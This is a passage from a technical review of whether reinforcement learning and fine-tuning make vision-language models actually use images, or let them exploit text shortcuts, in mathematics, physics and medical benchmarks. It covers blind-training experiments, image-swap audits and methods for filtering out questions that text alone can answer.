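| 300 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 45.3 | 41.3 |

By step 400 the model was still far better at geometry than before training, but its scores for locating points were 4 to 5 points lower. The intervals for both drops exclude zero. The benchmark score had also passed its peak by then, so training for too long may be part of the problem. In the first run, the benchmark score hardly changed between steps 100 and 400, but 137 of the 601 answers switched between right and wrong.

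These runs differed from the 100-step runs in several ways, any of which could have caused the decline. They lasted longer, allowed the vision encoder to change, used an unfiltered version of the training set, and rewarded format as well as correctness. Without a blind-trained copy for comparison, it is also unclear whether the images played a part.

Other groups have found mixed effects on perception. According to Ye and colleagues, one group's reasoning-focused RLVR improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mathematics but lowered its score on outlining objects in images. Another group found no significant change in perception on 50 MathVista problems. Bousselham and colleagues saw a small drop in perception after text-only training, but a comparable model trained on images had a similar drop. They attribute the drop to the focus on reasoning rather than the lack of images.

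### The same mistakes in separate runs

After only 100 steps, the three grey-canvas runs had lost some of the same ability, mostly on the same questions. Each run failed 45 to 51 named-point pairs that the untrained model had solved, while solving 22 to 24 new ones. All three runs lost 39 of the 59 pairs (66%) that at least one run lost. If the losses had been random, this overlap would have averaged about 1%.

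All three runs misread 40 of the same images, and on 39 of them they gave the same wrong answer. The most common error was answering 1 when the correct value was −1, which happened on 14 images.

The errors look more like misreadings of the axis than a preference for positive numbers, a possible habit from geometry, where lengths and angles are positive. Reading one unit too high and skipping zero explains the 14 errors and seven others, while dropping the minus sign explains the same 14 and only one other. Neither explanation covers all the answers.

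Missing training images can't be the whole cause, because on 29 of the 39 images at least one model trained with real diagrams gave the same wrong answer. All the runs started from the same model, which may have been close to making these errors already. A small shift during training would then be enough to produce the same wrong answers in different runs.

The 7B model, by contrast, got slightly better at locating named points after training with real diagrams. Its gains in reading marked values, 3.0 points after ordinary training and 1.7 after blind training, were too small to distinguish from zero. Before training, it had scored much higher than the 3B model on both tasks, at 76.8% for locating points and 67.3% for reading marked values.

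## Why does text-only training rival image training in medicine?

The best-known result in medicine compares image training with training on complete text questions that never had an image, whereas blind training in mathematics and physics used image questions with the images removed. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO in *MedVLThinker* to train Qwen2.5-VL on either written exam questions or questions about medical images, then tested every model on six benchmarks of medical image questions. Text training raised the 7B model's average accuracy by 1.38 points, compared with 0.16 for image training. For the 3B model, the gains were 4.05 and 3.14 points.

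The image questions used in training may have been poor, or the benchmarks may reward medical knowledge more than interpreting images. Evidence supports both explanations, and the lead is less solid than the averages suggest.

### Two unequal training sets

The text set, m23k, has 23,493 multiple-choice questions, largely from medical exams. The image set, PMC-VQA, has 176,948 questions that GPT-3.5 wrote from figures and captions in biomedical papers. Huang and colleagues had the untrained 3B model answer each question 16 times and dropped the questions it never got right or got right at least seven times. That left 16,512 text questions and 115,456 image questions.

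They suspect that data quality explains the gap. People wrote the text-only exam questions, while GPT-3.5 wrote the image questions, many of which may be simplistic, flawed or paired with a wrong answer. One further run fits this explanation: a 7B model trained on the text questions and then on the image questions averaged 49.8%, below the 53.5% it scored before any training.

But the text run was also longer. It made five passes over its questions, while the image run made one. Based on the stated batch sizes, I calculate that the text-trained model received about 1.4 times as many updates.

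The scores on each benchmark show where the lead comes from. These are for the 7B model, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Text-trained | Image-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA (figures from papers) | 49.3 | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| MMMU, health questions | 52.9 | 56.9 | 55.3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (expert exam questions) | 18.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 |
| PathVQA (microscope slides) | 65.4 | 66.8 | 57.1 |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 65.7 | 65.8 | 66.6 |
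| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 68.8 | 64.7 | 63.5 |
| Average | 53.5 | 54.9 | 53.7 |

Text-only training's overall lead comes entirely from PathVQA, where image training lowered the score by 8.3 points. On the other five benchmarks, image training raised scores by 1.9 points on average and text-only training by 1.4. The pattern is the same for the 3B model, where the image-trained version is about a point ahead without PathVQA.

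Leaving out PMC-VQA instead puts the text-trained 7B model ahead by 2.4 points, since that benchmark favours the image-trained model, which was trained on exactly that kind of question. The ranking therefore depends on which benchmarks are averaged. It is safer to say that the two kinds of training performed about equally well, which is still surprising when every test question has an image.

### Better image questions

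Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly tested the data-quality explanation in *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs*. They gave a large vision-language model each figure with its caption and the passage discussing it in the source paper, and had the model write a five-option question. A second model then checked the question against a list of rules, including that it must have one correct option and must not give the answer away.

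One rejected question described a breast tumour with "predominant tubular formation" and mild changes in the cell nuclei, then asked which feature best matched the tumour's grade. The correct option repeated the description almost word for word, so a reader could answer without seeing the slide.

The researchers trained the same Qwen models on 5,000 of the questions that passed. The 7B model averaged 57.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 54.9% after text training and 53.7% after training on PMC-VQA. The 3B model averaged 55.9%, compared with 53.2% and 52.3%. Training on well-made image questions can therefore work better than training on text questions, which supports the data-quality explanation.

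Most of the difference again comes from one benchmark. On VQA-RAD, the 7B model scored 77.2% after training on the new questions and 64.7% after text training, a gap that accounts for more than three quarters of the new questions' average lead. The text-trained model stayed slightly ahead on PathVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

The result also doesn't show that the model learned from the images, because a clearly written question with one right answer teaches more medicine than a muddled one, with or without its image. Separating the effect of the images from that of the clearer questions would require a matched run on the new questions without images, which neither study included.

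### Did training make the models look less?

Zafar and colleagues tested whether the medical models used their images. They compared three 7B models, namely the untrained one, the text-trained one and the one trained on PMC-VQA. Each model answered the same 400 questions, 100 each from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, once with the real image, once with a grey canvas and once with a swapped image. The figures below are percentages averaged over the four benchmarks, and the two drops are in percentage points.

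| | Untrained | Text-trained | Image-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real images | 56.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 |
| Accuracy, grey canvases | 43.5 | 44.8 | 46.2 |
| Accuracy, swapped images | 43.8 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| Blank drop | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Visual reliance score | 12.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Image sensitivity (answers that changed after a swap) | 48.2 | 50.0 | 39.8 |
| Right with the real image, wrong after the swap | 26.8 | 27.0 | 23.2 |
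| Wrong with the real image, right after the swap | 14.0 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Wrong both times, with different answers | 7.4 | 6.5 | 3.3 |

The last row is what remains of image sensitivity after subtracting the two rows above it.

Zafar and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves accuracy while weakening the link between image and answer, but their results only weakly support the accuracy gain. Out of 400 questions, the image-trained model got nine more right than the untrained model, and the text-trained model got one fewer. Replacing the image with a blank also lowered accuracy by about the same amount in all three models, so they depended on having a real image to about the same degree.

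The fall in image sensitivity is better evidence. The image-trained model changed 159 answers after the swap, and the untrained model changed 193. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 15 percentage points for the difference.

But about half of that fall comes from questions the model got wrong both times. Fewer switches between two wrong answers might only mean that training made the model's answers more consistent or better formatted. The untrained model may have handled the prompt poorly, since it scored 54% on the VQA-RAD sample but 68.8% on the full test that Huang and colleagues ran. Sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

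The clearest sign of a text-only shortcut is on PMC-VQA, the benchmark that shares its source with the image training set. With grey canvases in place of the images, the untrained model got 29% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the image-trained model got 48%. With real images, accuracy rose only from 50% to 57%. Blind retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains without images, therefore rose from about 0.16 to 0.72. Those ratios are rough because the sample had only 100 questions, but the 19-point rise on grey canvases is well outside the noise. On the other three benchmarks combined, the image-trained model did slightly worse on grey canvases than the untrained one, so whatever it had learned to do without images didn't carry over.

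On VQA-RAD, both trained models scored 63%, up from 54% before training. The text-trained model still scored 51% when grey canvases replaced the images. Zafar and colleagues point out that this is 81% of its accuracy with images, and treat it as definitive evidence that the benchmark can be solved from text. But the untrained model also retained 81% of its accuracy (44% with grey canvases, 54% with images), so training did not change the proportion. The version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues describe consists of yes/no questions. If the 100 sampled questions were also yes/no, 51% is about what random guessing would score.

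The image-trained model's image sensitivity on VQA-RAD fell from 43% to 29%, yet its visual reliance score rose from 9 to 17 points. A simple explanation for yes/no questions is that the trained model responded to the image less often but was right much more often when it did. The real image corrected 26 of the untrained model's answers and spoiled 17, compared with 23 corrected and 6 spoiled for the image-trained model. Zafar and colleagues instead attribute the rise to better text patterns, but that is unlikely because the text is the same with the right and wrong images, so a text pattern would help equally with both.

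The rise in accuracy on VQA-RAD may be an artifact of the sample or the prompt, since both trained models scored below the untrained one on the full test.

Zafar and colleagues report that on PathVQA, the text-trained model scored 65% with the wrong slide and 56% with the right one. The difference, its visual reliance score, is −9 points with an interval from −21 to 5, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small benefit from the right slide. The intervals for the other two models also include zero. Zafar and colleagues read this lack of significance as strong evidence of text shortcuts, but a test on 100 questions will often miss a real effect of ten points. The untrained model's accuracy on PathVQA fell 14 points when grey canvases replaced the slides.

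### Visual claims and unchanged answers

A model that ignores a scan may still write as if it had studied it. To detect this, Zafar and colleagues record a "novel visual claim" when the model's reasoning uses observational words such as "shows", "left" or "irregular" and adds something that isn't in the question. Their hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of questions on which the model makes such a claim and gives the same answer after the image swap.

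| | Untrained | Text-trained | Image-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a visual claim | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Makes a claim and keeps its answer after the swap | 38% | 40% | 43% |
| Keeps its answer, among responses with a claim | 54.5% | 53.4% | 60.9% |
| Keeps its answer, among all responses | 51.8% | 50.0% | 60.2% |

The last row is the complement of image sensitivity, and it nearly matches the row above. Responses with visual claims were about as likely to stay the same as responses in general, so the new measure adds little to image sensitivity. It also doesn't check whether a claim is true of the image.

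An unchanged answer can also be right, since some swaps bring in an image with the same correct answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with ones from other patients, testing swaps that kept the same correct answer separately from swaps that reversed it. Four of their eight systems clearly used the image. Those four kept 74% to 82% of their correct answers after a same-answer swap and changed 48% to 60% of them after an opposite-answer swap. Random swaps include both kinds, but the hallucination rate counts every unchanged answer as a failure.

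Zafar and colleagues give an example of the behavior the measure is meant to detect. They asked whether a patient's liver was normal but replaced the abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray. The image-trained model replied that it couldn't say for certain from a chest X-ray. The text-trained model said that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, then described the liver as normal in size and shape. The image-trained model behaved better in this case, although it has the higher hallucination rate.

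### How much is the benchmark, and how much the model?

The untrained model answered 43.5% of the 400 questions correctly when shown grey canvases, and both trained models scored within three points of that. Most of what these models can do without images therefore comes from the questions and from medical knowledge they had before training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, measured this on a much larger scale. They collected 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six sets of medical image questions and tested models with parts of each question missing. They then built a subset of 1,000 questions meant to resist shortcuts. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

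| The model receives | All 7,706 questions | Subset of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6 | 26.6 |
| Question and options | 54.0 | 5.2 |
| Image and options | 43.8 | 28.5 |
| Options only | 29.7 | 12.3 |

The first column averages 13 configurations of open models, which include general and medical models of many sizes. With chance at about 22%, blind retention on the full collection is 0.79. The scores listed for each model average lower, at 52.4% with all inputs and 46.5% without images, for reasons that are unclear, but they give a similar retention of about 0.8. This retention did not require reinforcement learning on image questions of the kind Huang and colleagues used.

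Wang and colleagues also edited questions to measure how much individual cues contributed to accuracy. In 306 questions where the correct option was the longest, GPT-5.4 lengthened one or two wrong options without changing their meaning. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, and models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often, which suggests that length itself was attracting them. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, lost only 1.8 points, with an interval that includes zero, while the small Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7. Removing wording about place or direction that made the correct option stand out lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on 101 questions. Replacing implausibly absolute wrong options, such as those with "only" or "all", lowered it by 3.5 points on another 101.

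These losses apply only to questions chosen because they contained the cue. Averaged over the whole collection, the three losses add up to less than half a point. Even if all 1,664 questions whose correct option is the longest lost 6.6 points, the overall average would fall by only 1.4 points. Option wording is a real flaw, but it can't explain 54% accuracy without images. The larger source must be the question text, which in medicine often includes the patient's age, symptoms, history and test results. Some of that text gives the answer away by accident, but much of it is evidence that a doctor would also use.

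Text-only accuracy on the subset is 5.2%, far below the 20% or more expected from random guessing. Removing clues from a question can lower a model's accuracy to chance but not far below it, so the score must partly reflect how Wang and colleagues chose the questions. They scored candidates for difficulty and dependence on the image, and kept fewer than a quarter. This selection favours questions on which the models' best guess from the text is wrong. Another model, with different guesses, would probably score higher.

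With all inputs supplied, accuracy was 26.6%, not much above chance. This could mean the models read medical images badly when the text doesn't help, but filtering for difficulty also selects flawed questions. Three medical experts examined 70 errors and attributed 29 to problems with the question or its data, 21 to reasoning failures and 15 to failures to understand the image.

### Learning the benchmark without its pictures

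A model can also learn a benchmark's patterns through ordinary supervised training. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only 3B language model on the 573,000 public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations also described X-rays plausibly, though it had never processed one. The wording and structure of the questions must therefore have carried enough information to produce the score.

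*SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled example from surgery. It has two versions of each question about video frames from gallbladder operations. The original names the instrument, as in "What action is the bipolar performing?" The other uses "the tool" instead and identifies it with a red box, an arrow, its position or a phrase such as "used by the operator's right hand". The frame and the correct answer are the same in both.

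They fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on the original wording, with no reinforcement learning. Its scores on the test frames were:

| Question type | Original question, with image | Original question, no image | Instrument not named, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action? | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| Which tissue or organ is the target? | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

On questions about actions, the model's score fell by 7 points when the image was removed and by 50 when the instrument's name was removed. A bipolar instrument is made for sealing tissue with heat, so its name is nearly enough to answer the question. The model had learned to associate instrument names with actions, but had apparently learned little about recognising an action in the image.

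The 50-point drop somewhat exaggerates the shortcut, because the model never trained on the reworded questions and may have struggled with the new phrasing. But on questions that link an instrument, an action and a target, the model scored higher with the image and no names (16.5) than with names and no image (6.4). Wording helps most where one word in the question predicts the answer. RLVR would reward the same association, but this experiment shows that a model can learn it without RLVR.

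### What this means for clinical claims

Text-only training can raise scores on these benchmarks, and a model with no image input can top a chest X-ray benchmark. A high score is therefore evidence that a model answers medical exam questions well, but not that it reads scans.

The chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues shows that a model can score well on some questions without being able to tell whether a finding is present. A text-only medical model scored 91.8% on a block of questions in which the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered "yes". Across all questions about whether a finding was present, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients with the finding and patients without it) was 49.4%, no better than chance. One multimodal medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question whatever the X-ray showed.

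Other systems did use the X-ray. On questions that needed it, the best multimodal system beat the text-only model by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy. But on a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

A developer who wants to claim that a model reads X-rays therefore has to test it by changing the image while keeping the question fixed, preferably using swaps that reverse the correct answer. The result holds only for the findings tested, since Lotfinia and colleagues found that use of the image varied by finding. A model that gets diagnoses right from the patient's history may still be useful to a doctor, but its score is no evidence of what it would notice on a scan that contradicts the history.

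Missing images are a separate hazard. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose images they had not attached, 200 times for each of five types, including skin photographs, heart tracings and brain scans. Some replies reported a normal result or declined to diagnose, but more diagnosed a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a model that behaves this way could still report a cancer.

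## Does filtering out questions solvable from text make a model look?

A model can earn reward without using the image when text alone is enough to answer the question. Benchmark designers have filtered out such questions for years, and some developers now remove them from training data. Filtering can lower a model's benchmark score without images to chance, but there is much weaker evidence that training on the remaining questions makes a model use images more.

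### How much of the data can models answer blind?

Ye and colleagues drew 4,096 questions from the training collection ViRL39K and gave them to Gemma-3 and InternVL3-9B, with and without the images. They tested the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B the same way on several benchmarks. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Model and questions | With image | Without | Chance | Blind retention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
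| Gemma-3, ViRL39K free-form | 43.0 | 31.2 | 0 | 0.73 (0.69 to 0.77) |
| InternVL3-9B, ViRL39K free-form | 26.9 | 13.0 | 0 | 0.49 (0.44 to 0.53) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MMMU multiple choice | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MathVista multiple choice | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 0.46 (0.35 to 0.56) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MathVista free-form | 50.4 | 11.5 | 0 | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.29) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |

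The ViRL39K figures probably overstate the problem a little, because chance accuracy is set to zero and a lucky guess at a small whole number counts as retained skill. But even if the true figures were half as large, a blind model would often earn reward on this collection.

On MathVista, the 3B model kept twice as much of its skill on multiple-choice questions as on free-form ones. The two groups contain different questions, so the answer options may not fully explain the difference.

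MMStar includes only questions that need visual evidence. It is the encouraging case, because the 3B model scored at chance on it without images. The best-known precedent for this kind of selection is MMMU-Pro, which starts from MMMU and removes questions that text-only models could answer.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced PAPO, a change to the training objective, in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*. They also sorted datasets by how much the questions depend on the image, which they judged by reading the questions instead of testing a model. The text of a "low" dependency question already contains much of the visual information, such as the length of an important side. A "medium" question gives part of it, and a "high" one gives little or none.

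| Levels found in the dataset | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Low and medium | Geometry3K, We-Math |
| Low, medium and high | MathVerse, MathVista, MMK12 |
| Medium and high | ViRL39K, the vision-centric part of MathVerse |
| High only | LogicVista, a counting benchmark, MMMU-Pro |

These classes don't match the audit results well. Wang's group found no low-dependency questions in ViRL39K, yet Gemma-3 kept almost three quarters of its free-form accuracy there without images. They found no high-dependency questions in Geometry3K, yet the untrained 3B model kept only 39% of its accuracy there without the diagrams. The models differ, so this isn't a strict comparison. But the classes describe whether the information is in the text or the image, while an audit measures how well a model does without the image. The text of a medium-dependency question leaves out some information, which a model that knows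 how textbook figures usually look can often fill in, as in the parallel-lines problem.

### Letting a model try without the image

The most direct filter is to have a model answer each question without the image and delete the questions the model gets right. *DRScaffold* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two text-only models, DeepSeek and Qwen-Max, to screen questions about crowded scenes and deleted only those that both answered correctly, which left 80.2% of the pool. It used the resulting data for supervised fine-tuning and testing.

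The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar step in preparing "cold start" data, the long worked solutions that a model learns to imitate before reinforcement learning. The Qwen team discarded any visual mathematics problem that its text model Qwen3-30B-nothink solved without the image.

The team's conclusion that the remaining problems need the image is too strong. The "nothink" model answers without a long chain of reasoning, so a model that reasons at length may still solve some of them from the text. The mirage study showed that the wording of the prompt matters too.

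### Letting a model try from a caption

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,200 visual problems built with a stricter filter. A strong vision-language model sees the image and the question and writes a detailed description of what is visible, without answering the question. A reasoning model then gets the question and the description, but no image, and tries five times. If it answers correctly at least three times, the filter removes the question.

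This filter also removes questions that can't be answered without looking at the image. If a question asks how many red cars are in a photograph, a captioner that sees the question can count them, and a reader can then answer from the caption. The filter therefore selects for problems that are hard to put into words, which suits a study of whether models benefit from drawing on images as they reason. For training, it would discard many questions that do require looking.

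Yan's group also removed the answer options where it could and rewrote the questions as free-form, leaving only 127 of the 1,200 with a fixed set of candidate answers. This reduces lucky guesses with less work than filtering, but it leaves clues in the question text.

### Asking a model to judge

Asking a model whether a question needs its image takes less compute than having it try to solve the question. *MTA-Agent* (2026), a recipe for training agents that search for information, uses GPT-5-mini this way as the first of five checks. The prompt contains the question and instructs the model to answer yes if only the image can determine a unique answer, and no if the answer would be the same whatever image appeared.

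Xiang and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to build the two sets for their blind-training experiments. They filtered PhysRL-38K, a collection of about 38,000 physics problems, down to the 8,000 or so (21%) that GPT-5-mini classified as vision-necessary, and called the result PhysRL-8K. The same filter kept about 22,000 (57%) of the questions in ViRL39K.

A judge that only reads the question can identify questions that obviously don't need an image, such as a request for the capital of France. It is less suited to questions that refer to a figure but can be answered by guessing without it. A careful judge should classify the parallel-lines problem as needing its diagram, yet a model solved it without one. A judge that sees one question at a time also can't detect that the correct option is usually the longest, or that most answers in the set are small whole numbers.

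A judge can work well alongside other checks. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in conversations with images, first removed questions that could be answered from the text without the images. It then used GPT-5.1 to remove those answerable from general knowledge, and people reviewed the rest in three rounds. On 634 of the final questions, GPT-5.4 answered 93.1% correctly with the evidence images and 1.7% without them. Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 89.4% to 1.9%. These questions ask about particular images from earlier in a conversation, so they are harder to guess than textbook problems.

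### Scoring visual necessity

The filters above give a yes or a no. Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, instead give every training example a number:

score = L_blind − L_image

L_image is the model's loss on the reference answer when it has the image, calculated as the average of −log(probability) over the answer's tokens. L_blind is the same loss with the image tokens hidden. One example, a question about regions given by coordinates, scored 3.47, which means that the image made each token of the answer about 32 times as likely on (geometric) average, since e^3.47 ≈ 32. A question about whether a cow's horn is large or small scored 0.21, which means the image made each token about 1.2 times as likely.

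A negative score means the image made the reference answer less likely. In one example, the reference answer is that the scene is outdoors, but the image shows furniture and walls.

Dong's group drops every example that scores zero or less, sorts the rest into 20 clusters by question topic, and keeps the highest-scoring examples in each cluster. Hiding the image gives the model an unfamiliar input, which could bias the scores. They argue that this does no harm because they only compare scores within a cluster, where any bias cancels out. That holds for the ranking, but a bias would still move some examples across the fixed cutoff at zero.

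The score also differs from the visual necessity measure of Ye's group, which subtracts one success rate from another. If an image raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.01 to 0.05, the log score is ln 5 = 1.61 and the difference is 0.04. If another image raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, the log score is 0.64 and the difference is 0.45. The two measures rank these questions in opposite orders. The difference in success rates is more useful for reinforcement learning because it measures how often looking would change the reward.

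Long answers cause another problem, because a model predicting a token with the image hidden can still see the earlier tokens of the reference answer. If a worked solution begins by reading the values off a chart, the rest is easy to predict without the chart. The average score then falls, even though the first line could not have been written without seeing the chart.

*VisualFLIP* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether answers depend on the relevant visual evidence, screens mathematics questions with a score that needs no answer key. It compares the model's probabilities for the answer options when it has the real image (P) and when noise replaces the whole image (Q), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

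KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

The designers drop a question if the divergence is 0.1 or less. Suppose a model without the image gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. If the real image raises one option to 0.7 and leaves 0.1 for each of the others, the divergence is 0.45 and the filter keeps the question. If the image raises one option only to 0.4, the divergence is 0.05 and the filter drops it. The calculation ignores whether the favoured option is correct, so the filter also keeps questions where the image shifts the model toward a wrong answer.

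### How often a filter gets it wrong

A filter can delete a question that needs the image if a solver guesses correctly, and keep a question that text can often answer if the solver happens to fail. The table compares two kinds of four-option question, assuming that every try is independent. Only the image can settle the first kind, so a blind solver is right 25% of the time. The second kind contains enough clues for a blind solver to be right 60% of the time. The last column gives the proportion of surviving questions that are leaky, meaning the 60% kind, when the original pool is an equal mix of the two.

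| Delete the question if | Image-dependent questions deleted | Leaky questions kept | Leaky share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| one solver is right in one try | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| two solvers are both right | 6.25% | 64% | 41% |
| a solver is right in at least 3 of 5 tries | 10.4% | 32% | 26% |
| any of three solvers is right | 58% | 6.4% | 13% |
| a solver is right in at least 8 of 16 tries | 2.7% | 14% | 13% |

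The two-solver rule that Shi's group used removes few good questions, but it only reduces leaky questions from 50% to 41% of the pool. It would keep 79% of this imaginary pool, close to the 80.2% that Shi's group kept. A high retention rate is therefore compatible with a lot of leakage, though this doesn't mean that half of their questions were leaky. The rule that Asadi's group used to clean benchmarks, which deletes a question when any of three solvers gets it right, removes nearly all the leaky questions but also more than half of the good ones.

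More tries reduce both errors, and sixteen would distinguish the two kinds of question fairly well. Ye and colleagues used sixteen tries to measure visual necessity, but they used the results only to describe their data, not to filter it. Sixteen blind tries at every question in ViRL39K would mean generating more than 600,000 answers.

Real tries are not independent, which makes the errors worse. If two language models both tend to choose the middle of a range, they will often be right together, and the two-solver rule will delete good questions at a rate of up to 25%, the rate for a single solver. If a model always gives the same answer, five tries provide no more information than one.

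The two-solver rule is also best at removing the questions from which a blind model would learn least under GRPO, which needs mixed groups, meaning groups with both right and wrong answers. By the earlier formula, a model that answers blind and is right 60% of the time gets a mixed group of five 91% of the time. At 95% accuracy, that drops to 23%, because the model usually gets all five right. The rule deletes 90% of the questions that solvers get right 95% of the time, but only 36% of those they get right 60% of the time.

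### Why clean questions can still make a leaky dataset

Even if a filter removed every question that could be answered reliably without its image, blind training could still raise the model's score. Xiang and colleagues found such gains on both of their filtered sets, sometimes as large as those from training with the real images.

A filter misses the patterns, described earlier, that questions unsolvable from text share. This is because it tests each question separately before training, with a solver that has never seen the rest of the collection. Reinforcement learning then shows the model thousands of these questions, with feedback.

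A text-only model topped a chest X-ray benchmark after training on the benchmark's public questions. Without that training, it would presumably have failed many of the held-out questions, and a filter based on it would have kept them.

A stricter filter would therefore train the solver on the text of part of the collection, then delete the questions in the rest that it could answer. This would catch patterns that span many questions. It would also delete some good questions, because training on the text unavoidably gives the solver practice in the subject too, as in the invented circuit problem.

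A blind gain on filtered data is thus weak evidence that the filter missed questions solvable from text, since training on unsolvable questions could also produce one. The evidence against filtering is that training on the filtered physics problems with their real images didn't close the gap between the text and picture versions. Removing text-solvable questions wasn't enough to make training specifically improve diagram reading.

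### Looking for a fair comparison

To test whether filtering helps, one would train the same model on filtered and unfiltered questions for the same number of updates, then compare them with counterfactual pairs or an image-swap test. Each run would need a blind copy. The experiment would also need a run on a random subset the same size as the filtered set, because a smaller set is repeated more often. At 256 questions per update, which Xiang's group used for Qwen3-VL-4B, 200 updates go through 38,000 problems about 1.3 times and 8,000 problems 6.4 times.

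Xiang and colleagues had what they needed for this test but didn't run it. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on the full PhysRL-38K to check that the collection was useful, and the model's accuracy rose on several held-out sets of physics problems. They did not compare that run with one on PhysRL-8K.

Two results from supervised training look like evidence for filtering. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 15% of LLaVA-665K that their score selected, about 100,000 examples, and it reached 100.2% of the performance of a model trained on the full set, averaged over ten benchmarks. On Vision-Flan, a collection of 186,000 examples, the model trained on the selected 15% reached 115.8% of full-set performance. These are good results, especially since the smaller runs used less than a sixth of the training. Dong and colleagues also compared their method with random selection and nine other methods,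 and report state-of-the-art performance.

But the benchmarks measure general accuracy, so a higher score doesn't show that the model relies more on images. The method also removes examples whose answer key contradicts the picture, so better labels could account for part of the gain.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the other result in *UniVLR*, which trains models to reason in internal visual vectors instead of words. When they added about 40,000 unfiltered puzzle examples to their training data, accuracy fell, so they kept 21,500 filtered ones. They attribute the drop to spurious correlations the model learned from the unfiltered examples.

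Their filter had a different purpose, though. It selected questions of medium difficulty by deleting those that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer from the original image without extra drawings or worked steps, and those that a 72B model got wrong even with that help. The two mixtures also differed in size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cleaner data from the effect of less data.

Ye and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test of the idea behind filtering, by adding a text shortcut instead of removing one. They trained one copy of a 7B model for 30 steps on questions about coordinate plots, such as which point is lowest. They trained another copy with the same plots, questions, reward and number of steps, but added a caption of the plot to each prompt, from which the model could usually read the answer.

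Both copies earned nearly full reward by the end of training. On new plots with 20 points and no caption, accuracy rose by 32.3 points for the model trained without captions and by 12.0 for the one trained with them. The gap was 20.3 points (interval 16.3 to 24.3 over three seeds), and the captioned runs did worse in every seed. Even when given captions at test, the models trained with captions were less accurate than those trained on the plots alone.

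This supports the premise of filtering, because a model learns less about reading pictures when it can earn the reward more easily from the text. But it is an extreme case, in which nearly every question leaks its answer through the text or none does, and the questions that don't leak were built for the purpose. Filtering an ordinary collection changes the proportion of leaky questions modestly, as in the table above, and the questions that remain were not designed to teach a model to look at the picture.

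### What filtering costs

The most obvious drawback of filtering is the loss of training data. Xiang's group used a judge that removed about 30,000 of 38,000 physics problems, which are already scarce compared with visual mathematics problems. Some of the removed problems would have been good physics practice. The Qwen team removed text-solvable problems from the visual half of its cold-start data, while about half of the whole set consisted of text-only problems. This suggests a way to avoid losing that practice, because a model can practise reasoning on complete text questions and learn to use images from the visual ones.

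Filtering can also narrow the range of skills in the data. Dong and colleagues found that geometry questions tend to score higher than questions about reading text in images. They select within clusters because keeping the top scores overall would have tilted the data towards geometry. Text-reading questions require the image, but they probably score lower because, as described above, the first few words of a transcription make the rest easy to guess.

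Filtering can also raise the share of mislabelled questions. A blind solver rarely agrees with a wrong answer key, so a filter that deletes the questions it gets right will keep most of the mislabelled ones. If 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the filter deletes 400 correctly labelled questions, the error rate rises from 3% to 5%. Training on the mislabelled questions rewards a model for answers that neither the text nor the picture supports. Unlike filters that only count blind successes, the score used by Dong's group partly avoids this problem, because an image that contradicts the key usually produces a negative score.

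Finally, a blind filter checks only whether the text is enough, so the questions that survive it may be too hard to learn from. The Qwen team also selected problems that its baseline models often failed, and a similar selection in *MedQA-MM* left a subset that had many flawed questions and on which open models did little better than chance. GRPO has nothing to reinforce on a question that the model never gets right. Ye and colleagues therefore require that the image raise the model's chance of success, and that the model sometimes succeed and sometimes fail when it has the image.

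## Can the training objective be made to reward use of the image?

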